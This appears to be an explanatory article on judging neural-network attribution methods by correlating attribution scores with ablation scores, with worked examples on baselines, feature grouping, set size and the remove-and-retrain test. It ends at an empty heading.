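# Pearson correlation between attribution scores and ablation scores as a measure of explanation quality

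## What is compared: attribution scores, ablation scores and Pearson's r

Researchers use the Pearson correlation between attribution scores and ablation scores, a number between −1 and 1, to judge explanations of neural networks. An attribution score is how much a part of the input or network contributed to the output, according to the explanation. To get the ablation scores, researchers remove each part in turn, run the network again and record how much the output changed. If the explanation is right about what mattered, parts with higher attribution scores should also have higher ablation scores, and the correlation measures how closely the scores follow this pattern.

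An attribution score is the number that an explanation method gives to one feature (a pixel, a word, a passage) or one internal component for its contribution to a chosen output. The scores for one input form an attribution map, which papers on image classifiers usually print as a heatmap. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes a colouring in which red marks features that raise the output and blue marks features that lower it.

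An ablation score is the model's output before removing a feature minus its output after removing it. A positive score means that the feature supported the output. Most networks cannot run with part of their input missing, so "removing" a feature usually means replacing it with an uninformative value, called the baseline. The baseline may be zero, a mean or a value from another input.

### An image and a prompt

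Zeiler and Fergus (2013) describe an early ablation experiment on images in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They slid a grey square across a photograph of a Pomeranian and recorded the probability that an image classifier gave to the correct label at each position. Here the feature is the patch under the square, the baseline is grey and the output is the probability of "pomeranian". This probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, so the face has a large positive ablation score. If the ball in the picture stayed visible while the face was covered, the classifier's top label became "tennis ball".

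Another of their photographs shows how an explanation and an ablation can give different results. In a picture of a car, the strongest feature in the network's fifth layer responded to text on the bodywork, but covering the wheel with the grey square changed the classifier's output most. Anyone who had used strength of response as an attribution score would have named the text as the main reason for the label.

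For language models the features are often passages of the prompt. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, gave a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, twelve short news items and a question about the colour that a certain ceramic coating turns when hot. Only the seventh item contains the answer, blue. They held the model's reply fixed and took as the output its log-probability, the logarithm of the probability that the model would write exactly that reply. Of the twelve possible deletions, deleting the seventh item lowered this number most. An attribution score that they computed from the gradient, without deleting anything, also put the seventh item first. (They subtract in the opposite order, so a harmful deletion appears in their plot as a negative number. With the definition above, the seventh item's ablation score is positive.)

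### Why a gradient can stand in for an ablation

Write f(x) for the chosen output on the input x, xᵢ for the value of feature i, and bᵢ for its baseline. The ablation score of feature i is

Δᵢ = f(x) − f(x with bᵢ in place of xᵢ).

The simplest attribution score that aims at the same quantity is the gradient times the difference from the baseline:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

The gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes when feature i alone changes slightly, starting from the actual input. With a baseline of zero, the formula reduces to the gradient times the input, and many papers call it that.

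The gradient alone measures how sensitive the output is to an input, rather than how much the input contributes to it. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with two investments, where a person's capital in ten years is 1.05 times the first plus 10 times the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds $1.05 to the final capital if put into the first investment and $10 if put into the second. But if the person invests $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first contributes $105,000 and the second only $10,000. Multiplying each gradient by the amount invested gives these two figures, and so does removing each investment and measuring how much the final capital falls.

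The two scores agree exactly here because the formula is linear. In a network they agree approximately, for the following reason. Replacing xᵢ by bᵢ is a step of length bᵢ − xᵢ. If the slope stayed the same along the whole step, the output would change by the slope times the length:

f(x with bᵢ in place of xᵢ) ≈ f(x) + (bᵢ − xᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

Subtracting both sides from f(x) gives Δᵢ ≈ aᵢ. This is a first-order Taylor approximation. *Photon* (2026) uses it to decide which image tokens a multimodal model can drop, and matches it to a criterion that Molchanov and colleagues proposed in 2016 for pruning neurons.

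The slope changes as the feature moves. Ancona and colleagues point out that, for a zero baseline, the ablation score equals the input times the *average* gradient between zero and the feature's actual value. The attribution score uses only the gradient at the actual value. For example, suppose f(x) equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 3 the function is flat, so the gradient and the attribution score are both zero. But setting the feature to its baseline of 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the ablation score is 1. Liaw and colleagues list this kind of underestimate among the ways gradient scores fail on prompts.

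*Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tests how closely gradient scores match ablation scores in a real model. The features are the tokens (words or word fragments) of the model's written-out reasoning. A token's ablation score is the drop in the log-probability of the correct answer when its internal activations are set to zero. On eight solutions to school-level maths problems by Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the researchers shrank the activations of one token in one layer step by step. In the quarter of cases with the largest effects, the median drop stayed within about 10 percent of the drop predicted from the gradient. The top 30 percent of tokens by gradient and the top 30 percent by ablation had 72 percent of their members in common, against 30 percent expected by chance.

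### Cost, and the use of ablation as a check

People accept this error because gradients take little compute. A forward pass runs the network from input to output. A backward pass, which is also used in training, works back from the output and computes the gradients for all features together. A whole attribution map therefore takes one forward and one backward pass, however many features there are. Ablation needs a new forward pass for every feature, so removing one pixel at a time from a 224 by 224 pixel image would take 50,176 forward passes.

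Sliding a larger mask over the image takes fewer runs, but it is still much slower than using gradients. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) timed both methods on eight image classifiers and 1,000 images. Gradient times input took 22.1 milliseconds per explanation on average, while sliding a mask took 11,011.1 milliseconds, about 500 times as long. *Beyond Correlation* (2026), which studies models that read images and text, keeps a gradient-based score for the same reason: exact ablation can need one extra evaluation per image token. Speed is a weaker reason to avoid ablation when there are few features. Liaw and colleagues concede that running all the deletions for their twelve news items may be faster than using their own estimation method.

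The slower ablation score can be used to check the faster attribution score because it does not assume a constant slope. It measures how the model's output changes when the feature is removed, while the attribution score predicts that change. A researcher can compute attribution maps for everything, then run ablations on a sample to see whether the predictions are accurate. The ablation score depends on the baseline, so it measures only the effect of that particular replacement.

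The correlation is meant to measure faithfulness, the extent to which an explanation accurately describes what the model does on a given input. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give the example of a clinician who reads an explanation to find out whether a model's diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. An unfaithful explanation could lead the clinician to trust the diagnosis for the wrong reasons.

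Faithfulness is different from plausibility, which is how convincing a person finds the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg drew this distinction in 2020, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) follows them in holding that an explanation can have either property without the other and that faithfulness comes in degrees. A fluent and persuasive explanation can miss the computations that produced the output and so hide a model's reliance on a spurious cue, a danger that *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses for language models. Judging heatmaps by eye makes it easy to mistake plausibility for faithfulness. As Ancona and colleagues warn, people favour maps that match their own expectations, so they may prefer a map that neatly outlines the object to one that accurately shows a network's unexpected behaviour. Measuring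 the correlation with ablation scores removes the viewer's preferences from the comparison.

### Pearson's r, worked by hand

Pearson's r is the covariance of two lists divided by the product of their standard deviations. For attribution scores aᵢ with mean ā and ablation scores Δᵢ with mean Δ̄, this comes to

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(Δᵢ − Δ̄) / √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(Δᵢ − Δ̄)² ).

Suppose an input has four features with attribution scores 4, 2, 1 and 1, and removing them one at a time gives ablation scores 3, 2, 2 and 1. Both lists have a mean of 2.

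| Feature | Attribution score | Ablation score | Attribution minus mean | Ablation minus mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The products add up to 3. The squared deviations add up to 4 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 6 for the attribution scores and 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 2 for the ablation scores. So r = 3 / √(6 × 2) = 3 / 3.46 = 0.87. The first feature contributes most of this because it is well above the mean in both lists. The value is below 1 because the explanation makes errors, such as giving features 3 and 4 the same score when removing feature 3 had twice the effect.

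Each feature can be plotted as a point, with its attribution score on the horizontal axis and its ablation score on the vertical axis. At r = 1, all the points lie on a straight line that slopes upward. The line may have any upward slope. Doubling all four attribution scores in the example leaves r at 0.87, even though each score now predicts twice as large a change. At r = −1, the points lie on a straight line that slopes downward, so the features with the highest attribution scores have the lowest ablation scores. This can mean that the explanation is very bad, or just that someone subtracted in the opposite order. At r = 0, the points show no straight-line trend, though they may still follow a curve. For example, attribution scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2 with ablation scores of 4, 1, 1 and 4 give an r of exactly 0, although each ablation score is the square of the attribution score. If all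 the scores in either list are equal, r is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks of the two lists, so it measures whether the features come in the same order and ignores how far apart their scores are. For the four features above it is 0.83, with tied features sharing the average of their ranks. The gap between Pearson and Spearman can be wider in practice. *DifFRACT* (2026), which compares predicted with actual ablation effects inside the image generator FLUX.1, reports median Pearson correlations of 0.78 for the part of the network that handles the image and 0.76 for the part that handles the text. The corresponding Spearman medians are 0.69 and 0.56.

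In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) applied this procedure to two language models. They trained a small module that edits a model's internal activations, token by token, to imitate the effect of adding a suggestion to the prompt or removing it. A gradient-based method gave each edit an attribution score. They then removed ten edits per text, one at a time, and plotted the effects against the scores. The median Spearman correlation was 0.58 for Gemma-4-E4B-it and 0.68 for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. When they used the size of each edit as a control, the correlations were 0.36 and 0.53. The attribution scores were therefore more informative than edit size, though perhaps by less than the gap suggests, because five of the ten edits were those with the largest attribution scores. Selecting edits this way spreads the scores out,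 which tends to raise their correlation with the effects.

That selection is one of many decisions behind a single value of r. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions and that studies should report theirs. The same goes for the correlation. Anyone who computes it has to settle:

1. what to remove, single features or groups of them;
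2. which baseline to put in place of what is gone, and which output to record;
3. whether to rescale the attribution map, or discard its signs, before the comparison;
4. whether to use Pearson's r, a rank correlation such as Spearman's, or a squared error;
5. whether to work on the input or on components inside the network, where the gradient shortcut goes by the name of attribution patching;
6. what value to expect from a good explanation and from a useless one, before calling the result high or low;
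7. how many removals and how many inputs to use, and whether to compute one correlation per input or a single one over all of them.

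## Choosing what to remove: single features or groups

Whether a researcher removes features one at a time or in groups can change which of two explanations gets the higher correlation. Three procedures are common. The faithfulness estimate removes single features, Sensitivity-n removes random sets of many sizes, and faithfulness correlation removes random sets of one fixed size. All three use Pearson's r, while a related measure called infidelity uses squared error.

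### Removing one feature at a time

In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) tested whether the features that an explanation marks as relevant matter to the model. For each of many inputs, they computed r between the attribution scores and the single-feature ablation scores, as in the worked example above, using the probability of the predicted class as the output. They then compared these correlations across explanation methods. Later papers call this r the faithfulness estimate.

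Their own model makes removing a feature unusually easy. Its output is a sum of terms, each a feature multiplied by a coefficient, and a neural network computes the coefficients separately for each input. To remove a feature, they set its coefficient to zero, so they need no baseline. They consider this more reliable than painting pixels black. But it also makes some of the agreement between attribution and ablation scores automatic, because deleting a term lowers the sum by exactly that term, and the other coefficients still come from the complete input.

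Removing features one at a time can miss their combined effect. Suppose a model outputs the larger of two features, and both equal 1. Removing either one leaves the output at 1, so both ablation scores are 0. Removing both lowers the output to 0. This is called an interaction, because the effect of removing one feature depends on which others are present. Neighbouring pixels often interact this way because they carry much the same information.

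### Removing sets of features

Ancona and colleagues defined a property that covers sets of any size. An attribution map satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every set S of n features,

Σ aᵢ (over the features i in S) = f(x) − f(x with all of S at the baseline).

For n = 1, this means each feature's attribution score equals its ablation score. When n is the total number of features, N, it means the attribution scores sum to the difference between the output on the input and the output on the baseline, which other papers call completeness.

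Real networks rarely satisfy the equation exactly, and there are far too many sets to try them all. Ancona and colleagues therefore measured how close each method comes:

1. Choose a size n and draw 100 random sets of n features from one input, with every feature equally likely.
2. For each set, add up the attribution scores, replace all the features in the set with zero and record the drop in the output.
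3. Compute r over the 100 pairs of numbers.
4. Average r over about 1,000 inputs, then repeat with other sizes, from one feature to about 80 percent of them.

This gives a curve of r against n for each explanation method. The test is more lenient than the definition, because doubling every attribution score violates the equation but leaves r unchanged. The test only works for n < N, because at n = N there is only one set and r is undefined.

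Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, kept the same comparison but fixed the set size in advance, so each explanation gets a single number, the faithfulness correlation, instead of a curve. The *MuFidelity* metric in DEEL's software library uses the same formula.

Descriptions of the faithfulness correlation differ on whether to sum or average the attribution scores in each set. Bhatt and colleagues define it with a sum but used an average in their experiments, and the documentation of Quantus, a widely used evaluation toolkit, also describes an average. If all sets are the same size, the choice doesn't affect r, because the average is the sum divided by a constant.

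### A worked example

Take the function

f(x) = 4x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃x₄

at the input (1, 1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zero. The output is 9. The product x₃x₄ is an interaction, since removing either factor wipes out the whole term and removing the other as well does no further damage.

Gradient times input gives the attribution map (4, 2, 3, 3). The four single-feature ablation scores are also 4, 2, 3 and 3, so the faithfulness estimate is 1.00.

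For comparison, take a map of Shapley values. Lloyd Shapley introduced these in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a team among its players. Here the players are features. Write v(S) for the output when the features in S have their actual values and all the others are at the baseline. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] · ( v(S with i added) − v(S) ),

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the size of S. In words, start from the baseline, switch the features on one by one and note how much the output changes when feature i comes on. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders.

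Feature 1 adds 4 in any order, and feature 2 adds 2. Feature 3 adds 3 if feature 4 is already on and nothing otherwise. Feature 4 comes before feature 3 in half of the orders, so feature 3 gets an average of 1.5, and so, by symmetry, does feature 4. The Shapley map is therefore (4, 2, 1.5, 1.5), which adds up to 9, because Shapley values always add up to the difference between f(x) and the output on the baseline. The gradient map adds up to 12.

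On single features, the Shapley map gets an r of only 0.69, because it halves the scores of features 3 and 4. On pairs, the results are:

| Pair removed | Ablation score | Sum of gradient times input | Sum of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 and 3 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 |
| 1 and 4 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 2 and 4 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 3 and 4 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

Gradient times input now has an r of 0.59, and the Shapley map has 0.86, which is the highest value any map can reach on these pairs. Removing three features at a time widens the gap:

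| Features removed at a time | r, gradient times input | r, Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.95 |

So gradient times input ranks first in tests that remove single features, and the Shapley map ranks first in tests that remove pairs or triples. Both rankings are valid. The gradient map correctly predicts the effect of removing one feature, while the Shapley map divides the credit for the product between its two factors, which suits the removal of larger sets.

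The table of pairs also shows how much a single large error can affect r. Gradient times input predicts five of the six ablation scores exactly and overestimates the sixth by 3. The Shapley map is exact for only two pairs and too low by 1.5 for each of the other four. The two maps have the same mean squared error, but the Shapley map's four equal errors lower r less than the single error of 3.

The example also shows why it helps to keep the set size fixed. If the four single features and the six pairs go into one calculation, gradient times input has an r of 0.86 with summed attribution scores and 0.43 with averaged ones. The r is higher with sums mainly because pairs have both larger sums and larger effects than single features. Even a useless map that gives all four features the same score has an r of 0.73 when its scores are summed.

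### What happens in real networks

Ancona and colleagues ran their test on image classifiers of several sizes and on two models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. One of the methods they tested, Occlusion-1, uses the single-feature ablation scores themselves as the explanation. Another, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the difference between the input and the baseline.

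Occlusion-1 had the highest correlation for the smallest sets, but its correlation fell steadily as the set size n grew in every experiment. Its perfect score at n = 1 is trivial because the test then compares the ablation scores with themselves. For larger sets, Ancona and colleagues recommend integrated gradients and related methods, which better capture the joint effects of many features. On simple models, though, Occlusion-1 had a fairly high correlation for medium-sized sets.

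The four-feature function shows this pattern. Occlusion-1 gives (4, 2, 3, 3), the same as gradient times input. Integrated gradients gives (4, 2, 1.5, 1.5), the same as the Shapley values, because the gradient with respect to x₃ is 3x₄, which rises from 0 to 3 along the line and averages 1.5.

A handwritten zero from their experiments illustrates this. Integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle of the digit, and Occlusion-1 did not. Either map could look better to a person. The researchers then deleted pixels in each map's order, highest scores first. For roughly the first 20 pixels, the output fell faster in the Occlusion-1 order. After that, it fell further in the integrated gradients order. They suggest that no single pixel in the middle matters much while its neighbours remain, but that deleting several together removes evidence for a zero.

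Ancona and colleagues proved that the five methods they compared all satisfy Sensitivity-n for every set size n if and only if the model is linear, or behaves linearly on the task at hand. The "if" direction is easy to show for a linear model. When f is a sum of terms cᵢxᵢ plus a constant, each method gives feature i the score cᵢxᵢ, and the effect of removing a set of features is the sum of their scores.

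The other half depends on each feature having only one score. Suppose that removing features i and j together has a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. Sensitivity-1 requires aᵢ and aⱼ to equal their separate ablation scores, while Sensitivity-2 requires them to add up to the joint score. In the example, a₃ and a₄ would each have to be 3 and also add up to 3. No method that gives one score per feature, including Shapley values, can satisfy both requirements.

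Interactions between features, not curvature, prevent single-feature ablation scores from adding up to the score for a set. The function x₁² + x₂ is nonlinear, but its features do not interact, so its single-feature ablation scores add up correctly for every set. Gradient times input still gives the wrong score for x₁, because the slope of x₁² at the input is steeper than its average slope between the input and zero.

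One of the film-review models, a very shallow network, came close to the linear case. All the methods had the highest possible correlation on it at almost every n, and each word seems to have contributed to the prediction independently of the others. A recurrent network, which reads the words in order, also reached 87.3 percent accuracy on this task, but on it integrated gradients and its faster approximation, DeepLIFT, no longer agreed, because the network multiplies some of its internal values together. How much the set size matters therefore depends on the model as well as the data.

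### How researchers choose the set size

There is no standard number of features to remove at once. Bhatt and colleagues removed two at a time on two small tabular datasets, and 10 or 20 from the inputs to a model that predicts sepsis in hospital patients. On the small datasets, SHAP had the highest correlations, 0.62 and 0.67, when the baseline was zero. SHAP estimates Shapley values from a sample of feature sets. Shapley values themselves may not be the reason it did best, because a different way of estimating them scored only 0.46 and 0.32.

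For the sepsis model, the size changed the winner. With a zero baseline, these were the correlations for three of the methods:

| Method | 10 features removed | 20 features removed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gradient times input | 0.54 | 0.59 |

DeepLIFT fell from first place to third. Bhatt and colleagues write that faithfulness increases with the size of the set until the set contains all the informative features. Their figures for this model offer little support for this, since faithfulness rose for three of the six methods they tested and fell for the other three.

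The number of features removed together does not always matter so much. *VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) ranked eight versions of three explanation methods on small images of digits, measurements of wine and data from Parkinson's patients. The rankings were similar under the faithfulness estimate, which removes single features, and the faithfulness correlation, which here removed 100 random sets of six. SHAP with replacement values sampled from the data had the best average rank on both measures, 2.13. The versions of LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs on altered copies of the input, came last or near last. Changing the baseline altered the rankings far more than changing the set size did.

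Six features make up about 9 percent of the 64 pixels in a digit, 30 percent of the 20 Parkinson's measurements and more than half of the 11 wine measurements. Quantus removes 224 features at a time by default, which is less than half a percent of a 224 by 224 pixel photograph but 29 percent of a 28 by 28 pixel digit. The toolkit's *Tutorial Metric Parameterisation Analysis* warns that the result is likely to be sensitive to the set size, the baseline and the number of random sets.

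A default like this would exceed the number of features in a table with few columns. BEExAI, a toolkit for tabular data, caps the set size at the number of features. This prevents an error, but at the cap every set contains all the features, so the sets are identical and the correlation cannot be computed.

Expressing the set size as a percentage makes inputs of different sizes easier to compare. The software library attribench does this for Sensitivity-n. Its users choose the smallest and largest percentage, the number of steps between them and the number of random sets at each step. Testing every size on a large image is usually impractical. With 100 sets per size, going up to 80 percent of a 224 by 224 pixel photograph in steps of one pixel would take about 4 million forward passes. Testing a handful of sizes takes far fewer passes and, unlike testing a single size, can still show whether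 two curves cross.

The best number of features to remove at once also depends on what the explanation is for. Finding the one word that would change a model's answer requires accurate scores for single removals, while measuring how much a diagnosis depends on a region of a scan calls for testing sets of features about as large as that region.

### Pixels, patches, words or sentences

None of the three procedures defines what counts as one feature. A pixel in a colour photograph is three numbers, and each word in the film-review models was a list of 32. Ancona and colleagues set all the numbers for a pixel or word to zero together, and added up the gradient scores of those numbers to get one attribution score. Any larger group that a researcher removes together also needs a single attribution score.

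Larger units can hide an interaction by putting it inside a single feature. In the four-feature example, suppose x₃ and x₄ are two halves of one patch. The model and the two attribution methods stay the same, but there are now three features, with ablation scores of 4, 2 and 3. Adding up the Shapley values within the patch gives attribution scores of 4, 2 and 3, so r rises from 0.69 to 1.00. Adding up gradient times input gives 4, 2 and 6, so r falls from 1.00 to 0.50.

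Pixels are the smallest units of an image, and using them requires no assumption about which parts belong together. But Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that explanations based on raw pixels tend to be noisy, hard to interpret and sensitive to changes that people cannot see. Redundancy between neighbouring features is also strongest when each feature is a single pixel. When Ancona and colleagues slid grey squares of different sizes over a photograph, the heatmap concentrated on the main subject only with the larger squares.

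Correlations for pixels can be very low. Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026), in *H-Sets*, measured the faithfulness correlation of six methods on four image classifiers, using everyday photographs from ImageNet and pictures of birds. Integrated gradients scored between −0.017 and −0.004 across the eight combinations of classifier and dataset. Their own method, H-Sets, scored between 0.009 and 0.251. Another method scored higher than H-Sets in two of the eight combinations, although they report that H-Sets beats the others throughout, and most of the gaps are smaller than the variation they report between runs. The values may be low partly because the removed pixels are scattered at random. Removing them leaves the objects in the picture recognisable and adds a speckled pattern, whose effect on the network is not the sum of the effects of its dots.

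Removing neighbouring pixels together, in patches or segments, avoids this. A square grid of patches is simple but cuts through objects. Segments follow visible outlines but vary in size, and larger segments tend to have both larger summed scores and larger effects, which can raise r just as mixing set sizes does. Patches and segments also lose detail, the objection Mehrotra and colleagues raise against patch-based explanations.

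H-Sets instead searches for groups of pixels that interact. It starts from a pixel with a high attribution score and uses second derivatives to find others whose influence depends on it. In the four-feature function, the second derivative is 3 with respect to x₃ and x₄ and zero for every other pair. The method keeps adding pixels to a group up to a limit of 2,000 for ImageNet and 3,000 for the birds, and by default it gives priority to pixels within the same segment of the image.

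To see whether the segments help, Mehrotra and colleagues also ran H-Sets without them. They scored the maps by how far the network's performance falls when the highest-scoring pixels are replaced. On the bird pictures, segments improved the score for three of the four classifiers, for example from 0.56 to 0.65. On ImageNet, the score clearly improved for only one classifier. They also tried the method on a digit classifier trained with a small telltale patch in each image. The map highlighted the patch, so in this test the segments did not hide the model's reliance on something meaningless. H-Sets is much slower than integrated gradients, averaging 16 to 46 seconds per image on ImageNet compared with a quarter of a second or less.

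The units removed can also be properties of the image instead of parts of it. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola point out that doctors looking for tumours consider how rough, irregular or elongated the tissue is. Scores for such properties would be easier for a doctor to use than scores for pixels. But an ordinary classifier has no separate input for irregularity, so removing that property requires either a model built for the purpose, like theirs, or a convincing way to edit the image.

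For text, removing single words works well if the model treats them independently, as the shallow film-review network nearly did. It works less well for a phrase such as "not good", because deleting "not" reverses the meaning while deleting both words removes an opinion. The effects of deleting each word separately therefore do not add up to the effect of deleting both. Deleting a word can also leave an ungrammatical sentence, and the model's output may change for that reason alone.

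Removing whole sentences or passages leaves readable text and keeps most such phrases intact. There are also far fewer sentences or passages to test. The prompt with twelve news items that Liaw and colleagues used has only 66 pairs of items and 4,096 possible subsets, so a researcher could test every subset instead of a random sample. However, a correlation over single items would have just twelve data points. And a score for the seventh item shows that it contains the answer to the question about the coating, but not that the model used the word "blue".

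## Choosing the replacement value and the output to measure

A feature's ablation score can change with the baseline used to replace it. The ablation score also depends on the output measured, because removing a feature can greatly change a model's raw score for a class while barely changing the predicted probability of that class.

### What each baseline measures

| Baseline | What the ablation score measures | Main weakness |
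|---|---|---|
| Zero or black | The effect of the actual value compared with zero | Zero may itself mean something to the model |
| Dataset mean | The effect of differing from the average | Outlines can survive as weaker contrasts |
| Blur | The effect of fine detail | Smooth areas hardly change |
| Random noise | The effect of the actual value compared with an arbitrary one | Scores vary from draw to draw |
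| Inpainting (a generative model fills the gap) | What the feature adds to its surroundings | The filling can restore the evidence |
| Value from another input | The effect of the actual value compared with others in the data | Features may appear in impossible combinations |

The meaning of zero depends on the data. In a raw photograph zero is black, but many researchers subtract the dataset mean before training, which makes zero the average colour. In a medical record it can be an extreme value. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, give the example of a model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. Setting blood sugar to zero in this model's input represents a dying patient rather than a missing measurement.

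The mean is less extreme but can leave information behind. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) point out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* that replacing every pixel along an edge with the mean colour only changes the edge's contrast, whereas random colours remove more of the edge. Blurring removes edges but barely changes a patch of clear sky, so the patch's ablation score is close to zero even if the model relies on the sky's colour.

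There are two ways to take a value from other inputs, which Sarpong and Commey call marginal and conditional. A marginal replacement ignores the rest of the input. For images, *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022) describes a version that fills the gap with pixels from other training images. A conditional replacement has to fit the features that remain, which is also the aim of inpainting. (For a language model's internal activations, the replacement often comes from a run on a corrupted prompt.)

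Marginal and conditional replacements give the same results only if the features are independent. Suppose two features always have equal values and the model uses only the first. A marginal replacement changes the first feature and reveals its effect. A conditional replacement has to match the second feature, so it puts the same value back. The ablation score is then zero, although the model depends entirely on the first feature.

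### The blind spot of a black baseline

Quantus uses a black baseline in its ImageNet example. With this baseline, a pixel that is already black has an ablation score of zero, even if the model relies on it. Attribution methods with the same baseline also miss the importance of black pixels. When Sturmfels and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a photograph of a killer whale, the map did not highlight the animal's black parts.

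Take a picture of four pixels, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a model whose score for "killer whale" is

f(x) = 5(1 − x₁) + 3(1 − x₂) + 2x₃ + x₄.

The score rises as the first two pixels get darker and the last two get lighter. If the first two are black and the last two white, the ablation scores are:

| Pixel | Black baseline | Mid-grey baseline (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (black) | 0 | 2.5 |
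| 2 (black) | 0 | 1.5 |
| 3 (white) | 2 | 1 |
| 4 (white) | 1 | 0.5 |

Because the model is linear, attribution scores computed as the gradient times the difference from the baseline exactly equal the ablation scores when both use the same baseline. The correlation r is therefore 1 whether that baseline is black or grey. However, the pixel that matters most with the grey baseline gets a score of zero with the black one. A perfect correlation is therefore possible even when the attribution and ablation scores both miss a feature.

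If the attribution scores use black and the ablation scores use grey, r falls to −0.66, even though both sets of scores are correct. Both should therefore use the same baseline. A comparison of several explanation methods should also state each method's baseline, since the ablation may favour a method whose baseline matches the replacement value. Sturmfels and colleagues saw signs of this in a test on 1,000 correctly classified photographs. When they removed pixels by blurring, integrated gradients with a blurred baseline did especially well.

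Replacing pixels with any fixed colour leaves pixels of that colour unchanged, so they score zero even if they matter to the output. Replacing each pixel with the value farthest from its own avoids this, but the result resembles a photographic negative and still contains much of the picture. Averaging the scores over many baselines from the training data works better but takes more runs.

### Inputs unlike the training data

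Blacking out parts of a photograph produces an image unlike anything most image classifiers saw in training. The output may change because the image is unusual, even if the blacked-out pixels contained nothing useful.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be by replacing a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant value. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier trained on unaltered photographs fell from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent, but new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53 percent. The remaining pixels still held most of the information needed to classify the photographs, so the original network must have failed mainly because the altered pictures were unfamiliar.

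If the replacement value lowers the output by the same extra amount at every removal, r stays the same, because the formula subtracts the mean. If the extra amount varies at random, r falls. When it varies as much as the real effects do and is unrelated to them, a perfect map has an expected r of about 0.71. The extra change can also raise r. For example, bright pixels stand out most when painted black, and gradient times input also tends to give them scores of larger magnitude.

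Researchers can check how unusual their altered inputs are. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) estimates the density of the real data and looks for altered series that fall where the density is low. Such inputs are hard to avoid altogether because some explanations also depend on them. Sturmfels and colleagues note that integrated gradients runs the network on unnatural images partway between the baseline and the input.

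### Retraining without the features

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring pixels, for example the top 30 percent, with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger fall counts in favour of the explanation method.

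The new network was trained on such images, so their strangeness no longer explains a fall in accuracy. But the test yields one accuracy per method and removal level, so it cannot measure the quality of a single map. It also requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets and trained five networks for each setting.

The most serious objection to retraining is that it tests a different model. Suppose two features carry the same information and the original model uses only the first. An accurate map gives the first feature all the credit. When that feature is removed, the retrained model learns to use the second and does just as well, so the accurate map looks useless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ, but argue that a fall in accuracy still makes it very likely that the removed pixels were informative to the original model, and that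 testing several removal levels can expose redundant features. That is reasonable, but ROAR still measures which pixels are useful in the dataset more than how a particular model uses them. *GANMEX* (2020) also points out this limitation.

A retrained network can also use the shape of the removed area to get the right answer. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which a network has to classify whether an object is on the left or the right. Removing the pixels that a good map highlights removes the object and leaves a hole on the same side. The retrained network can use the position of the hole to classify the image, so its accuracy stays high and the good map scores badly.

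Blurring an attribution map tends to improve its score, even though blurring cannot add information about the model. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) smoothed nine kinds of map on three datasets. In 76 of 81 comparisons, the smoothed map led to lower accuracy after retraining, which counts as better. A likely reason is that the pixels removed using a smooth map form solid areas. On photographs of birds, removing half the pixels as one random rectangle cut accuracy to 28 percent, while removing half as scattered dots left it at 71 percent.

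### Other remedies

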